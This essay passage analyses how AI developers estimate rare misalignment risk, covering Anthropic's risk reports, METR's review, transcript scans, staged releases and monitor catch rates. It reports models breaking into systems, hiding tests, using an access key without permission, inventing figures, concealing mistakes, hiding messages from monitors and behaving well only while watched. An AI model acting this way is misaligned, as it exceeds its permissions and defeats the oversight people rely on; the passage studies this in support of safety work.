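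Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), written in April for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a fuller reason. Bad behavior can survive from a model's early training or arise by accident from examples that each look harmless. Developers can't be sure that later training has removed it from every situation. But Anthropic sees no reason to expect such behavior to be strategic, covert or consistent across contexts. This makes a long plot unlikely, since a model that sabotages one job may not continue the sabotage in the next.

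The argument is much weaker against a single damaging act. Anthropic acknowledges this and worries mainly about a context that both brings out misbehavior and offers a good opportunity to do harm. It expects this combination to be "rare, but possible".

How often the coding agent's trigger occurs in a life-critical job depends on whether the two are related. Suppose the trigger occurs in one job in 20,000, and one job in 100 involves software that people's lives depend on. If these are independent, they coincide in one job in two million. But if the trigger occurs only in life-critical jobs, they coincide in one job in 20,000. Some connection is plausible, because the agent hides tests when no one reviews its work, which is also when a hidden test is most dangerous.

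Most of the argument depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If a model could hide its misconduct from tests and monitors, finding none would be poor evidence that it behaves well. Anthropic also has some evidence from trying to create misaligned models, where small changes to its normal training didn't readily produce subtle misalignment. However, that study used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which were much less capable than Mythos Preview.

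The August report lists among its limitations that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be "harder to find and more harmful than we expect". Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic also thinks models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe, and may understand Anthropic's monitoring better than the company assumes. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Anthropic had already warned in February that narrowly targeted bad behaviors, such as backdoors from poisoned training data, would be "especially difficult to catch".

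Anthropic raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### METR's doubts

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed with the report about how sensitive the alignment assessment was.

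METR accepted that the assessment had found no evidence of dangerous coherent goals, but was unsure whether Opus 4.6 could have hidden such goals from it. The assessment had missed some mild misbehavior, so METR thought similar behavior might remain undetected. It also relied heavily on artificial scenarios, without an in-depth study of how recognizing them as artificial changed the model's behavior. Anthropic argued that generating new scenarios for each run largely reduced this problem, but METR expected models to recognize those too. Some honeypots had few runs, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, did most of the grading.

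METR also objected that Anthropic never specified how much misbehavior, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous coherent goals. This is a serious gap because a developer that hasn't decided beforehand what would change its mind can dismiss each mild case as too minor, and readers can't tell whether any result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

METR's confidence also rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Such a record comes from real jobs, so it avoids many of the problems with tests, but it includes only incidents that somebody has noticed. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems during an evaluation in January, and Anthropic didn't discover this until August. METR's statement about public use was correct because the incident happened before the model's release, but the transcript already existed when METR wrote its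 review.

The August report received a more limited review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questions the report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low. METR assessed Anthropic's reasoning but didn't run its own search for misbehavior. For its separate investigation of the break-ins, METR has access to transcripts and employees, who may share confidential information.

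### What the logs add

A developer can also search records of what its models have already done. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents. This first search missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, including the January break-in. Anthropic found these transcripts only while assembling records for METR.

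The later scan of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again, which is useful but weak evidence that it can detect such incidents. A scan that catches only half of them would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Earlier searches had already found these four, so they may be easier to detect than any that remain. Claude also reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, so the scan would have missed a coding agent that hid a test offline.

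The scans don't give a base rate for ordinary use either. One of the four incidents consisted of four separate runs, so there were seven runs in all, six of them in the first search. Depending on the pool, this gives very different rates:

- about one run in 23,500 among the evaluation runs in the first search
- about one in 69 million among the transcripts in the later scan

Neither pool represents what customers do with Claude. In every break-in, the instructions told Claude to attack a computer system, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards in its released models. The company thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but it is based on a comparison of the situations, not on either number.

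To get a base rate, Anthropic would need a random sample of ordinary jobs and a judge with a known error rate. For the conditions behind the break-ins, it would need to know how many runs combined open internet access with instructions that denied it.

OpenAI's disclosures in September 2026 show how much depends on which records someone reads. The company announced six cases, and Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes five kinds of conduct. Engadget doesn't report how OpenAI noticed each one, but the descriptions suggest where the evidence would be:

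| What the models did | Where a judge would probably have to look |
|---|---|
| Used an exposed access key without permission, then invented earnings figures for a California county | The tool calls, and the source given for the figures |
| Uploaded a list of lakes in order to cite it | The tool calls, and the origin of the cited page |
| Wrote instructions for concealing mistakes | The notes a model leaves for its later work |
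| Used an internal software repository as a message board | The records of several agents together |
| Shared files through public file-hosting sites | The tool calls or network records |

The list of lakes was correct, so a judge who read only the answer would probably have approved it. A judge who read one agent's whole trajectory might still have thought a message in the repository was a normal part of the work. A tester who reports finding nothing should therefore say what the judge read.

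### Releasing a model in stages

A developer that hasn't found every trigger can still release the model to a few customers first, monitor what happens, and return to an older version if something goes wrong.

For the coding agent, this could work well. Suppose the first customers give it 10,000 jobs a day and it hides a test in one of every 66,667. The first case should come after about a week on average, with a 95% chance of at least one within 20 days. If the monitor catches 80% of cases, the developer needs 25 days for a 95% chance of catching one. By then the agent will have hidden a test in about four jobs, which the customers may be able to repair. The same number of test runs would have taken centuries of agent time, but the customers wanted these jobs done anyway. The mix of jobs also matches real use, at least by these customers.

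A staged release doesn't limit what the model does inside the company that developed it. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only a small set of outside customers, so it left harm from outside use out of its assessment. But its own staff used the model heavily, and the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the assessment considered.

Some researchers have become more optimistic, partly because mistakes can be corrected. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former AI safety researcher quoted in Transformer, thinks alignment is easier than expected "because we can fail at it many times and still be OK". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, still fears there won't be enough time to correct mistakes.

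Anthropic's August report also relies on repeated failures. For harm that it can reverse, Anthropic expects a misaligned model to make several attempts, some where monitors can see them. Anthropic would then probably detect at least one and respond.

If a monitor has only a 30% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. But if the first attempt does irreversible harm, only the 30% chance of catching that attempt matters. The monitor also has to block the action, because an alert an hour later is too late. Rolling back to an older version of the model doesn't help if, for example, the current one has already copied itself to a server that the developer doesn't control.

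Anthropic argues that irreversible harm from its internal use is likely to be mitigated too. Its checks on the break-ins are only partly reassuring. Its new live monitors caught the behavior reliably, but the classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped only two of the three incidents it tested. Three incidents are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but a miss rate of one in three would be far too high if a single miss were catastrophic.

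A clean record in early use can also mislead, because a model might decide it can't risk getting caught and behave well for many months. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that models up to Opus 4.6 would do this without earlier failures that would have given a warning, but concedes that good behavior in use wouldn't be enough evidence against it. Even a model that doesn't plan this way could have a misleading record if it misbehaves only when it has an unusually valuable opportunity, since the first customers may never create one.

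Researchers disagree about how much of the danger comes from such rare cases. Rohan Subramani suggests in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026) that misalignment could carry more than a 10% risk of existential catastrophe even if AI systems do what people intend on the vast majority of inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that systems with consistently unintended goals probably account for most of the risk, though he isn't confident.

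When a single failure can't be undone, the developer has to limit what the agent can do. Anthropic believes the break-ins wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. If the coding agent repairs software for pacemakers, the company can keep a copy of the original tests where the agent can't edit it, and have a person run them before any patient receives the update. That would catch a disabled test even if nobody found out what makes the agent disable it.
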